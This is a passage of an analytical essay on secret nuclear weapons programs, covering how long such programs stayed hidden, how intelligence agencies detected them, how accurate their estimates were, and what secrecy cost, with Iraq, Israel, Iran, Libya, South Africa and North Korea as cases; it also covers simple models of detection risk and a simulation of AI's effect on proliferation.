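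Excluding Syria, the median delay was at most three and a half years to suspicion and about seven years to confirmation. Ten sites in seven countries are too few for a reliable average, and the delays to confirmation ranged from one to 28 years.

How long a program stayed secret also depends heavily on which dates are used. Fordow stayed secret for two years by Iran's own account of when it began building, rather than up to seven. Libya's program stayed secret for 12 years after its first agreement with Khan, but for only three after it first ran a centrifuge successfully. For Kangson, the uncertain date is that of its discovery. American intelligence noticed the building after five years and suspected its purpose after eight. The public heard of it after 16, and official photographs confirmed its purpose after 22.

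Argentina's dates are uncertain because the CIA may have overstated how early it knew about the country's enrichment plant. The agency later claimed to have known since 1981. In *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Bollfrass compared American, British and West German intelligence on Argentina and India, and found that no CIA assessment before 1985 mentions the plant. A former Argentine official's account may explain the omission. He said the American embassy's nuclear attaché had asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite images, and the Argentines "organized a false visit in which everything was camouflaged". Israel staged similar visits at Dimona for most of a decade.

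### Why people gave away more than instruments did

In five of the eleven rows, the main source was someone who talked, such as a technician, a defector, an exile or a member of a smuggling network. Two governments voluntarily revealed their plants. Satellites photographed most of the sites but gave the first clear warning only of South Africa's test shafts. Elsewhere, analysts usually needed a tip before they understood the images. Intelligence services have not made public how they found Fordow and Al Kibar, so this count may understate the role of intercepted messages and other secret methods.

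Routine inspection of declared sites was not the main source in any row, though it did expose one false declaration, in North Korea in 1992. North Korea had told the IAEA that it had reprocessed reactor fuel in a single campaign. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) recounts that the isotopes in inspectors' samples indicated three campaigns. The difference mattered because a full load of fuel from the reactor at Yongbyon contained about 8 kg of plutonium, one significant quantity. But the inspectors already had access to the complex, and the samples revealed past activity there rather than the location of a hidden site.

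R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, thinks people are still the best source of information about secret programs. He told MIT News' *Explained* in 2018 that the most powerful insights into Iran's program had come from traditional intelligence, not IAEA inspections. But he considers such intelligence unreliable in closed societies such as North Korea.

### What can sensors detect from a distance?

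Instruments are least useful against centrifuge plants, which are the easiest to hide. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could now develop a basic machine without foreign help. He argues that the properties of centrifuges make a secret program "enormously difficult" to detect. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's description of a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps as little as $20 million.

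A centrifuge plant emits little that can be detected from a distance, except when it leaks. If uranium hexafluoride escapes, it reacts with moisture in the air and leaves a fine dust of uranyl fluoride, a compound found only in uranium processing. Kemp proposed placing cheap sensors around a country to catch this dust, then using weather records to trace it back to a few city blocks. But leaks are rare, and the sensors would have to be more sensitive than any available at the time. Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, found that nobody had deployed a robust detection system of this kind. He blamed high costs, technical limits, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about how strong the signals would be. He expected long-term verification to depend on other methods.

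Neutrino detectors have a similar limitation. Neutrinos pass through almost anything, so a state cannot use shielding to hide the neutrinos that reprocessing waste gives off. For the same reason, a detector catches very few of them. By the 2019 paper's estimates, a detector 25 meters from the waste of a full reactor core at Yongbyon could find it with one to two ton-years of exposure (a ton-year is one ton of detector running for a year). At 100 meters it would need 50 to 200 ton-years, because neutrinos from the working reactor nearby would drown out the signal. Because the detector has to be so close, it can help inspectors at a known site but not analysts searching a whole country for a hidden one.

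Kemp's argument is strongest for a plant that makes one bomb's worth of material a year. Fordow and Kangson were larger, with room for roughly 3,000 to 4,000 centrifuges each, and outsiders eventually found both.

### How accurate were the intelligence estimates?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether American intelligence exaggerates nuclear programs. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, examined its record on 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. Montgomery found, according to Koch's *Weapons grade*, that it had overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of them and that existing policy often distorted the analysis. Bollfrass describes the published study by Montgomery and Mount as one of two that found a tendency to overestimate, with some underestimates.

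Bollfrass, however, writes in Good Authority that, by his own count, American and British estimates of nuclear programs were correct well over 90% of the time. He adds that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

The two researchers were partly counting different things. Montgomery counted countries, while Bollfrass scored individual assessments, most of them from the Cold War. A country that analysts described correctly in ten reports and exaggerated in one could count as a failure in the first study and as ten successes in the second.

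The scores also depend on what was known when the researcher assigned them. In 2010 Montgomery considered American warnings about North Korean enrichment dubious. That November North Korea showed Hecker its hall of 2,000 centrifuges, and Kangson may have been running since 2003. The early warnings may still have exaggerated the program's size, but the suspicion behind them was sound. Scoring a warning before a hidden plant is discovered can therefore make overestimates look more common than they were.

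In the Argentine and Indian cases, analysts usually described existing technology correctly but had more trouble judging intentions. In 1969 British intelligence promised six months' warning of an Indian atmospheric test and longer for a full underground one, but acknowledged that India could prepare a mere demonstration at short notice. In August 1972 American agencies estimated a roughly even chance that India would test a device in the next several years and call it peaceful. They then paid less attention to the question, and neither government had any warning of India's test in May 1974. An American review found that the few reports pointing to a test had received little attention, and that each group of intelligence collectors had assumed another was responsible for finding hard evidence.

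Bollfrass also found that estimates tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter, and worse for programs that imported a lot. The second result is surprising because Libya's suppliers exposed its program. That supply network was easy to penetrate once its members were known, but it had already helped Pakistan, whose progress British and American intelligence underestimated despite watching Khan's purchases.

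### How many programs are missing from the record?

A table of discoveries leaves out programs that nobody has discovered, which makes the delays look too short. A plant that is still secret has a delay at least as long as its age. Adding three such plants, each more than nine years old, would raise the median delay to confirmation from about seven years to nine.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few programs remain undiscovered. First, states usually want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, and both require others to know the weapons exist. Of the ten states widely thought to have acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. Second, secrets come out when leaders or their interests change, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

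The first reason is persuasive for finished arsenals but much less so for plants. A government that wants only the option of a bomb has no reason to announce a small enrichment plant, and a government whose attempt failed has a reason to keep quiet. The second reason works slowly. Syria's fuel store took almost 19 years to surface. Programs from the 1970s and 1980s have had time to come to light this way, but most from the past 15 years have not. Any undiscovered plants are therefore most likely to be recent, small centrifuge plants in countries whose governments have not changed.

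The inspection record cannot rule out such gaps. Baker notes that the older safeguards also missed Yugoslav weapons research and South Korean purchases. The stronger system, which includes the Additional Protocol, has almost never been tested. On Baker's reading of Iran's conduct, Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons program under it. Inspectors sampled three suspected Iranian sites, at least some of them after tips from other governments, and found processed uranium at all three. That was a success, but it was not clear how long after the activity they took the samples. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there were undeclared material or activities in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

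### Kumchang-ri and Iraq were false alarms

In 1998 American intelligence suspected that a large underground site at Kumchang-ri, in northwestern North Korea, was meant for a secret reactor or reprocessing plant. Either would have broken a 1994 agreement that froze North Korea's plutonium production. After months of negotiation, an American team visited in May 1999 and found unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant and was poorly suited to either. A second visit a year later found no change.

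The satellite images had shown real digging, but the analysts had guessed wrong about its purpose. Empty tunnels don't fully prove that a site has no nuclear purpose, since a visitor to Fordow a few years before its exposure would also have seen only tunnels. But nobody has since produced evidence that Kumchang-ri was a nuclear site, and the visit settled the dispute at the time without force.

The error about Iraq was far more serious. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The evidence included Iraqi attempts to buy aluminum tubes that most agencies thought were for centrifuges. IAEA inspectors returned that November and reported in March 2003 that they had found no sign of a revival. The United States invaded anyway, and the Iraq Survey Group later established that the program had ended in 1991.

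Gareth Porter, a journalist critical of American policy, blames a political climate in which people assumed that Iraq had weapons programs, which fits Montgomery's wider finding. Bollfrass points to Iraq's having deceived inspectors before, its failure to cooperate fully, and its probably deliberate vagueness about its weapons to deter Iran. These explanations could both be true. Analysts had also missed the calutrons for nine years, which gave them a reason to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment.

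An inspection can correct a false alarm only if the government that raised it accepts the findings. Inspectors visited in both cases, but the American government did not accept what they reported from Iraq.

A rate of false alarms can't be estimated from two cases. Agencies presumably drop many suspicions without publishing them, so the record of false alarms is as incomplete as the record of hidden plants. Both cases became public because the United States acted on them.

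### Will AI help hiders or detectors?

AI could reduce the number of specialists a secret program needs, but it could also help analysts search satellite images and trade records. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) simulates this contest. It gives hiders and detectors each a capability score and subtracts the detectors' score from the hiders'. Hiders start at 20 and detectors at 50, and the resulting gap of minus 30 represents the common view that detection now has the advantage. A positive gap would mean that a secret program is more likely to succeed.

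The hiders' score then follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly at first and leveling off later, because companies improve general-purpose AI for commercial reasons. The detectors' score rises in steps because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis, as they did after Iraq in 1991. The scenarios range from one in which AI soon stops helping hiders to one in which it removes most of their constraints. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection may no longer be enough unless governments also control the technologies that help hiders.

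This is a simulation, not evidence about real programs, and Allison and Herzog say it is not meant to predict. They assume the starting scores and the rule that hiders improve smoothly while detectors improve only after crises. If detection did not improve, hiders would catch up once their score had grown two and a half times. That could take a year or two or much longer, depending on the growth rate chosen, and it would never happen if AI stopped helping hiders early enough.

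The historical basis for the stepwise rule is reasonable, but the claim that AI will quickly help hiders is more disputed. Montgomery argued in 2025 that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programs, as they often have with new equipment. Allison and Herzog cite this argument and reply that general-purpose AI is different because many countries already have people who know how to use it. Neither view has yet been tested in a known nuclear program.

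## How large was the price of secrecy?

Most secret programs ran for several years before anyone confirmed what they were doing. The price of that secrecy is hard to estimate because no known accounts list it as a separate expense. It has to be estimated by comparing each program with a hypothetical open version.

### Three measures

The cost ratio is what the hidden program cost divided by what an open one would have cost, so a ratio of 3 means the hidden program cost three times as much. The delay is how much longer the hidden program took than an open one would have. The capacity ratio is the hidden plant's output divided by the output of the plant the state would have built openly. A capacity ratio of 25% means the state gave up three-quarters of the open plant's output.

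One of these figures can look good because another is bad. A government that builds a quarter-sized plant to avoid notice may spend less than an open program would, so its cost ratio falls below 1 even though it gave up much of the output. The ratios also depend on whether output means what a plant could make or what it did make. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges but enriched nothing while it was secret. The capacity ratios below use planned or installed capacity.

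### Choosing the open program

The open program used for comparison should differ from the real one only in not having to hide. It should start in the same year, employ the same engineers and aim for the same number of weapons. The number of weapons matters most in practice, because a state that wants several bombs a year will spend more than one that wants a single bomb, whether or not it hides. If the open program aims for far fewer weapons than the real one, the comparison will wrongly attribute the extra spending to secrecy.

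Deciding how other governments would have reacted to an open program is harder. Comparing the secret program with an open one that other governments left alone counts the costs of embargoes and bunkers as costs of secrecy. Comparing it with an open program that they opposed would isolate the extra cost of concealment, but nobody has estimated what such a program would have cost. The usual solution is to make the first comparison and then subtract the costs that had other causes.

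Official forecasts are a poor guide to how long an open program would take. *Botching the Bomb* (Jacques Hymans, 2012) notes that most American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s were that Iran would have nuclear weapons by 2000. Officials later moved the date to 2005, then 2010, then 2015.

Comparing one country's spending over time can be more useful. The historian Amatzia Baram, in a 1994 article summarized by acamedia.info, estimated that Iraq was spending $300 million a year on nuclear work by 1976, the year it bought the Osirak reactor, and an average of $1.5 billion a year from 1982 to 1990, when it was hiding entire plants. The second figure is five times the first, but American prices roughly doubled between 1976 and the mid-1980s, so if Baram did not adjust for inflation, the real ratio is about two and a half. Iraq's program was also more ambitious in the second period, when it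 tried several enrichment methods and worked on the bomb itself, so secrecy can explain only part of the increase.

### What do the 1993 estimates include?

The most detailed baseline is the Office of Technology Assessment's cost estimate, in 1992 dollars, for a small, open plutonium program. It covers every step from mining the uranium to building the first weapons.

| Item | Estimated cost ($ million) |
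|---|---|
| Uranium mine | 1.5 to 15 |
| Mill to concentrate the ore | 8 to 9 |
| Plant to convert the concentrate to metal | 12 to 14 |
| Fuel fabrication plant | 6 to 10 |
| Reactor of 30 megawatts (thermal) | 35 to 100 |
| Reprocessing plant | 12 to 36 |
| Research, development and testing for these plants | 10 to 30 |
| Starting them up | 15 to 45 |
| Design and manufacture of the first weapons | 20 to 65 |
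| Total, as published | 120 to 300 |

The low figures add up to the published minimum. The high ones add up to $324 million, so the published maximum is slightly too low. The Office of Technology Assessment adapted the list from a 1984 book by Stephen Meyer. The research and weapon costs come from early British and French experience, but were reduced because later programs could learn from earlier ones.

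The estimate is for a very modest program that would make about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The cheapest versions of the reactor and the reprocessing plant have little radiation shielding. The estimate excludes missiles or aircraft, a nuclear test, and the cost of running the plants after they start up. It also assumes that nobody opposes the program. The Office of Technology Assessment called the total "unrealistically low", since few countries would start such a program openly, but considered it usable for comparison. The summary chapter of the office's full study, *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), which includes this estimate, puts the cheapest open route at about $200 million.

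### How many times over did Iraq pay?

Davis and Kay estimated the cost for Iraq at $5 billion to $10 billion. Dividing that by $200 million gives a cost ratio of 25 to 50. Dividing it by the full range of $120 million to $300 million gives a ratio of 17 to 83.

The Office of Technology Assessment gave inconsistent figures for Iraq. Its summary chapter says Iraq spent 10 to 20 times the cost of a minimal program, while its nuclear weapons chapter says over 20 times. The office's better-known estimate, that a large secret program can cost 10 to 50 times as much as a minimal open one, seems to be based on Iraq too. The office says such a program can cost upwards of $10 billion, which is 50 times $200 million. If the upper figure came from that calculation, it restates Iraq's ratio and cannot be used as independent evidence about Iraq or as a rule for other countries.

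The baseline is also too small for Iraq. The summary chapter gives four reasons for Iraq's high spending: several enrichment methods, complex and sometimes redundant plants, secrecy, and the wish for a fairly substantial nuclear capability. The last would also apply to an open program with the same ambition. Iraq's two calutron plants and its centrifuge plant were meant to make up to 40 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, or more than twice that if Iraq fed the calutrons low-enriched uranium. By the Office of Technology Assessment's figures, two calutron plants of this size would cost at least $400 million. A reactor large enough for 10 to 20 bombs a year would cost $400 million to $1 billion, not counting reprocessing. If an open Iraqi program would have cost between $400 million and $1 billion, the cost ratio falls to between 5 and 25.

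The total for Iraq is even less certain than the baseline. Davis and Kay estimated the value of the equipment and staff that Iraq put into the program rather than adding up what it paid, so their figure depends on how many people they counted. They put the workforce at 27,000, Baram put it at 18,000 to 20,000, and a UN official quoted in 1994 said about 12,000. Baram's average for yearly spending implies a total of about $13.5 billion from 1982 to 1990.

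At the other extreme, Hymans writes that Iraq spent $1 billion on ten years of work, but gives no breakdown. Albright writes that enrichment alone cost more than $1 billion, so Hymans's figure is probably a minimum. If Iraq spent $1 billion, the ratio to an open program of the same ambition is only 1 to 2.5. The ratio therefore depends more on which source we use for Iraq's spending than on any assumption about secrecy.

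The delay is equally uncertain. Iraq began in January 1982 and would probably have had its first bomb's worth of material in 1994 or 1995, after 12 or 13 years. By the Office of Technology Assessment's figures, an open program would have needed five to seven years to build a large reactor and about another year to obtain plutonium, which is four to seven years less than Iraq's program. However, some experts thought that practical difficulties could double the construction time, and in that case Iraq lost little or no time compared with an open program.

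### Did Fordow give up 94% of its capacity?

Iran planned about 3,000 centrifuges for Fordow and about 50,000 for Natanz. Taken at face value, these figures would suggest that Fordow had 6% of Natanz's planned capacity, and that Iran gave up the other 94% to hide Fordow.

Iran had only planned the 50,000 machines. It had installed 8,300 at Natanz when Fordow became public, which raises the ratio to 36%. Only about 4,000 of those were working a year later, which would raise it to 75%. But these figures compare Fordow with another plant rather than with the one Iran would have built in its place. If an open weapons program would have built a finishing plant of the same size, the ratio would be about 100%.

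Fordow's true capacity ratio is probably much nearer 100% than 6%. Documents in the seized archive show that Iran had settled on the plant's output by the early 2000s, before it had any centrifuges running at Natanz, so the designers could not have known how badly the machines would perform. This timing contradicts Barzashka's argument that Iran planned Fordow around its centrifuges' actual rather than hoped-for performance, which would have meant knowingly accepting a low output.

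North Korea shows that a hidden plant can be larger than an open one. Lewis and Lair estimate that Kangson had twice the capacity of the hall that Hecker saw at Yongbyon in 2010, and 60% of the combined capacity of all three halls there in 2022.

### Why Libya has no cost per unit

Cost per kilogram is a poor way to compare programs that produced little or no enriched uranium. Libya enriched none, so its cost per kilogram is undefined whether it spent $1 million or $1 billion. Iraq made a few grams of highly enriched uranium, which works out to roughly a billion dollars a gram by Davis and Kay's estimate. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector quoted by Hymans, called Iraq's program one of the most expensive in history by that standard. The figure reflects Iraq's failure, but it would have been the same if a larger share of the budget had gone to secrecy.

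The cost ratio is misleading for Libya too, because Libya never received a working plant. NTI reports two claims about Libya's spending, and the higher one, $100 million, only matches the low end of the Office of Technology Assessment's range for a large centrifuge plant. The resulting ratio of at most 1 compares the price of an incomplete set of parts with the price of a finished plant, so it doesn't show that secrecy added nothing to the cost. A cost ratio makes sense only if both programs reach about the same stage.

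### Estimates for each case

The table lists the estimates before they are divided among causes. "Medium" confidence means that good records support the figure and the open comparison is reasonably close. "Low" means that at least one of these conditions is not met. No case is rated "high", because nobody can observe how the same program would have gone if run openly.

| Case | Measure | Range | Confidence |
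|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Cost ratio | 1 to 1.2 | Low |
| | Delay | 0 to 3 years | Low |
| | Capacity ratio | About 100% | Medium |
| Iraq | Cost ratio | 5 to 25, or 1 to 2.5 on Hymans's total | Low |
| | Delay | 0 to 7 years | Low |
| Libya | All three | No estimate possible | None |
| Iran, Fordow | Capacity ratio | 6 to 100%, probably near the top | Low |
| North Korea, Kangson | Capacity ratio | 60 to 200% | Low |
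| South Africa, weapons only | Cost ratio | 0.8 to 2.9 | Low |
| | Delay | 0 to 5 years | Low |
| Syria | All three | No estimate possible | None |

Israel's cost ratio is a judgment, because no record separates the spending on deception. If the staff at Dimona spent three weeks a year preparing for American visits, that was about 6% of their time. The false walls and some of the digging added further cost. Adding one-fifth to the whole cost for secrecy seems generous. The upper figure for delay comes from the American prediction that Israel would have weapons-grade plutonium by 1963–64, two or three years before it reportedly did. The capacity ratio is firmer, since Israel enlarged its reactor and lied about the reactor's power.

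South Africa's ratio covers only the weapons work and leaves out the uranium. Armscor spent about $51 million to $58 million on running costs and new buildings, at the 1994 exchange rate. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that designing and making an open program's first weapons would cost $20 million to $65 million. South Africa built six weapons in secret for roughly that sum. The rand was worth more when South Africa spent most of the money, so the true ratio is probably higher, but nothing suggests a multiple like Iraq's. The possible five-year delay is the time between Armscor's first device and the first one that met Armscor's own standards.

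Syria has no published costs and no firm start date, so even a rough figure would be a guess.

### Did weak institutions cost more than secrecy?

Hymans, a political scientist, argues that most recent nuclear weapons programs were slow because their governments managed them badly. By his count, seven countries started weapons projects before 1970, and all seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten countries that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, after about 17 years on average.

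Hymans thinks scientists do well on nuclear weapons projects when managers respect their professional judgment. Rulers of states with weak institutions tend to rely on threats and rewards instead, which makes the staff cautious and divided. He does not think money explains the difference, because China succeeded while its people were starving and oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed. He also does not attribute most of the slowdown to inspections and export controls, which became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, about 20 years after the slowdown began.

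Iraq is Hymans's main example. Hussein Kamel, who took over the program in 1987, asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The team head thought it would take two years but said one, for fear of displeasing Kamel. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run. Kamel also made rival groups repeat each other's work, demanded sudden technical changes, and divided the effort. He did not abruptly replace calutrons with centrifuges, contrary to a 2013 Carnegie Endowment review of Hymans's work, since Iraq was still installing calutrons at Tarmiya in 1990.

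Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), which draws on archives and fieldwork, also blames weak institutions, but it emphasizes leaders' ignorance more than bullying. Dictators who concentrate power in their own hands weaken the institutions that could have told them how a complicated project was going. According to CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Saddam Hussein fragmented Iraq's state and Muammar Qadhafi dismantled Libya's.

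In 1985 Saddam's leading scientists promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the date, but nobody wanted to tell him. When they could no longer deny the delay, they blamed an agency that Kamel ran, and Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the program. Kamel then threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but never carried out the threat.

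Libya was worse off. Scientists often stayed away from work, and the government could not simply fire them because it had so few. Staff left equipment in its boxes because they feared that the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it. At the Soviet-supplied research reactor, sand clogged the cooling pipes. That reactor was declared and under IAEA safeguards, which makes it the closest thing in these cases to a test of how Libya managed nuclear work in the open. Secrecy cannot explain why it ran badly.

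The two scholars disagree about what Kamel did to Iraq's program. Hymans thinks he ruined it, and that it had crumbled from within before the 1991 war. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it began to make some progress after the reorganization, partly because Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad. She thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. The centrifuge group's progress with German help supports her view of Kamel's effect.

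Other secret programs succeeded, which supports the management explanation by showing that secrecy alone does not make a program fail. The Office of Technology Assessment estimates that the Manhattan Project cost about $10 billion in 1992 dollars. That is the top of Davis and Kay's range for Iraq, but the Manhattan Project had made enough material for three bombs by August 1945. Israel finished its secret program in about nine years.

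But Hymans probably gives too little weight to suppliers' refusals to sell. Exporters were already refusing to sell complete plants in the 1970s. His average for later successes comes from only three countries. He also thought poor management might defeat Iran's program, but by June 2025 Iran had built up a large stock of 60% enriched uranium, mostly in plants that everyone knew about. This suggests that poor management is a smaller obstacle for a program that can work openly for many years.

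### Secrecy can cause bad management

Secrecy can contribute to bad management. A leader who hides a program has few people besides those running it to ask whether it is working. Its scientists cannot publish results for others to check, and each group may know little about what the others are doing. Libya spread its nuclear work over many places, and in 2004 it revealed ten more sites to the IAEA, according to NTI. South Africa's security rules limited whom it could hire. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that outside experts could speed up a weapons program considerably, mainly by steering it away from dead ends, but a secret program has fewer chances to hire them.

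One of Hymans's own examples shows how openness can correct a mistake. After the Second World War, Argentina's president, Juan Perón, put the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter in charge of the country's nuclear program. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had produced controlled fusion. Scientists around the world laughed, and Perón realized only then that he had hired a man who was partly a fraud. If he had kept the claim secret, he might have paid for the work much longer.

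Poor progress can also lead to secrecy. Hymans notes that Iran often hid weapons work because the work was at an early stage or going badly. If governments tend to hide their weakest projects, hidden programs will look inefficient even where secrecy did no harm.

Secrecy therefore probably makes weak management worse without being its main cause. It did little visible damage to Israel's program, and Libya's declared reactor ran badly even though it wasn't secret.

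### Dividing Iraq's excess

Iraq is the only case with enough figures to divide the excess cost numerically. The calculation below uses the midpoints of Davis and Kay's range ($7.5 billion) and the open baseline ($700 million), and assigns half of the excess to management. Neither Hymans nor Braut-Hegghammer gives such a share, so one half is an assumption, used to show how sensitive the result is to that share.

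Iraq spent an estimated $165 million on protection by building Ash Sharqat, an unequipped copy of Tarmiya meant largely as a spare. The estimate is based on the known cost of Tarmiya's buildings and power station, which was about the same amount.

| | Davis and Kay's midpoint | Hymans's total |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's spending | $7.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Open program | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
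| Excess | $6.8 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Half of the excess, for poor management | $3.4 billion | $0.15 billion |
| Protection | About $0.2 billion | The remaining $0.15 billion |
| Left for denied supplies and concealment | $3.2 billion | Nothing |
| Cost ratio, all causes | 11 | 1.4 |
| Cost ratio without the management half | 6 | 1.2 |
| Cost ratio for concealment alone, at half of what is left | 3.3 | 1 |

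Assigning half of the excess to management cuts Iraq's ratio from 11 to 6. The range based on the one-bomb baseline of $200 million falls from 25 to 50 down to about 13 to 25.

There is no good evidence for how to divide the last $3.2 billion between denied supplies and concealment. Iraq copied its power supplies for secrecy, but it made its own magnet iron partly to depend less on suppliers. An even split gives a concealment ratio of 3.3. The same method gives about 7 with the highest total and the lowest baseline. With Hymans's total, management and the second plant account for the whole excess, leaving no extra cost for concealment.

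If secrecy caused a quarter of the bad management, concealment accounts for another $850 million, and the ratio rises from 3.3 to 4.5. A plausible range for Iraq is therefore 1 to 7, with the most likely value perhaps 2 to 4. Confidence in this estimate is low, and the range is far below the multiple of 10 to 50 that people sometimes assume.

Delays can't simply be added up as spending can, because they can overlap. Even if Iraq had bought its power supplies openly, it would still have had to wait until June 1990 for magnet iron. Removing secrecy might have saved it years or no time at all, depending on which problem was holding up the rest of the program.

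For the other countries, the evidence only suggests which cause was largest. It was probably protection at Fordow, weak institutions and denied supplies in Libya, and a mixture of denied supplies and security rules in South Africa. Concealment was probably the largest cause only in Israel, where the total excess was small.

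## Does a slower, quieter program stay hidden longer?

A slower secret program gives others more years in which to discover it. Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, thinks this helps governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Hiding makes a program less efficient and "gives you time to detect" it, he said in IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017). A government that chooses a slow, quiet method is betting that the lower risk of discovery each year outweighs the extra years.

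### The chance of finishing unseen

Suppose outsiders have the same chance, h, of detecting a program each year, whatever happened in earlier years. Its chance of going undetected for one year is 1 − h. If the program needs T years, it has to do this T times in a row, so its chance of finishing undetected is (1 − h)^T. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Program | Yearly chance of discovery | Years needed | Chance of finishing unseen |
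|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20% | 5 | 33% |
| Half the risk, twice the time | 10% | 10 | 35% |
| Half the risk, more than twice the time | 10% | 12 | 28% |

A program that halves its yearly risk of detection but takes twice as long is almost as likely to be detected before it finishes. If it takes two years more than that, it is more likely to be detected than the fast program.

Let g be the slow program's yearly risk and S the years it needs. The two programs are equally likely to stay hidden when (1 − h)^T = (1 − g)^S, or S/T = ln(1 − h)/ln(1 − g). In this example the quiet program breaks even at 10.6 years. For small risks this ratio is close to h/g, so slowing down helps only if it cuts the yearly risk by a larger factor than it lengthens the program. A method that takes three times as long has to cut the yearly risk to roughly a third to break even.

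Yearly risks of 10% and 20% are roughly in line with the historical cases. The median delay in those cases was at most three and a half years to suspicion and about seven to confirmation. These delays correspond to constant yearly risks of about 18% and 9%. The true risks are probably lower, since the medians leave out programs that nobody has found.

Discovery does not always end a program, as South Africa and Fordow show. If half of discovered programs still finish, the overall chances of finishing rise to 66%, 67% and 64%. The gap between the fast program and the slow ones shrinks, and secrecy matters less.

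### Risk that grows with the program

A constant risk of detection is unrealistic, because a program becomes easier to notice once it starts building, hiring and buying equipment. If the risk changes from year to year, the chance of finishing unseen is the product of each year's chance of staying unseen.

Suppose a program spends five years on research at a 3% annual risk of detection, then five years on building and production at 17%. The average risk is still 10%, and the chance of finishing undetected is 34%, close to the chance under a constant risk. But the effect of a delay depends on when it happens. Two more years of research lower the chance to 32%, while two more years of building and production lower it to 23%.

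This helps explain why Argentina, Iran and North Korea hid their early enrichment work and then revealed larger plants. Iraq was delayed at the worse stage, struggling with its calutrons after it had built the Tarmiya plant. Syria lost its reactor after President Assad "came within weeks of the finish line", as Narang puts it in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*.

The risk of discovery can also fall over time, because analysts who have accepted an innocent explanation look less hard, as happened after the first American visits to Dimona. But programs that are still secret after ten years were probably the best hidden to begin with, so a low rate of discovery among old programs doesn't prove that any single program becomes safer with age.

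### When silence looks suspicious

A rival government can also draw conclusions from the passage of time. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models two states, one developing a bomb and the other deciding whether to attack first. The program starts in an early stage and may move to a late one, where it has a chance λ of producing a weapon each period. The rival has a chance σ each period of learning which stage the program is in. In the case relevant here, it attacks if it learns that the stage is late.

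In the late stage, the program therefore succeeds only if it finishes before it is found out. Bas and Coe show that the probability of this is at most λ/(λ + σ − λσ). If the chances of finishing and of being found out are both 20% a year, the limit is 56%, and if both are 10%, it is 53%. These figures are higher than those in the table because the finishing date is now uncertain and some programs finish early by luck. But as in the table, going half as fast at half the risk gains nothing.

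The real chance may be lower than this limit, because the rival may attack without learning anything new. It knows that the program is continuing, so the longer it goes without news, the more likely it thinks the late stage is. Suppose the program has a 10% chance each year of moving from the early stage to the late one, and then a 20% chance each year of finishing. By Bas and Coe's formula, a rival that was initially certain the program was in the early stage would put the probability of the late stage at 26% after five years without news and 36% after ten, with its estimate eventually leveling off at 44%.

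If the final stage is half as fast, with a 10% chance of finishing each year, the rival's estimates rise to 33% after five years and 50% after ten, and keep rising toward 100%. A slower final stage makes the rival more worried even though it has seen nothing. In the model, the rival can then start a preventive war against a program that is still at the early stage.

In the model, the rival already knows about the program and would learn at once if it produced a bomb. Neither assumption held for every program. Western governments did not suspect Iraq's calutrons, so they were not alarmed when they heard nothing about them. Israel and South Africa did not announce their first weapons. The simpler formula is the better guide for a program that nobody suspects.

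Bas and Coe also conclude that better monitoring or measures that delay a program may encourage a state to seek nuclear weapons. One plausible reason is that a rival who expects a warning can wait, which makes starting a program safer. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* includes sabotage and the ability to launch preventive attacks among the policies that could backfire.

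A program can also benefit a state without producing a bomb. In *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018), Bas and Coe argue that governments are most likely to reach a deal when a program is rudimentary or when they believe it is close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and continue its program. Such a state may gain a lot by staying hidden until the program is advanced, even if someone then discovers it.

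### One hider in ten

*Seeking The Bomb* (Switzer, 2024), a review of Narang's book of the same name, reports that by Narang's count ten states tried to build nuclear weapons in secret and only South Africa succeeded.

Narang predicts which of four strategies a state will choose. A state without an acute security threat, without a domestic consensus for the bomb, or with a formal guarantee from a great power will hedge, keeping the option open without building a weapon. Among the others, a state that is too strong for anyone to stop will sprint. A weaker state that a major power finds useful can build under that power's protection, which Narang calls sheltered pursuit. A state that is open to attack and has no protector will hide its program.

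| Strategy | Examples | Obtained nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India | 6 of 6 |
| Sheltered pursuit | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | 3 of 3 |
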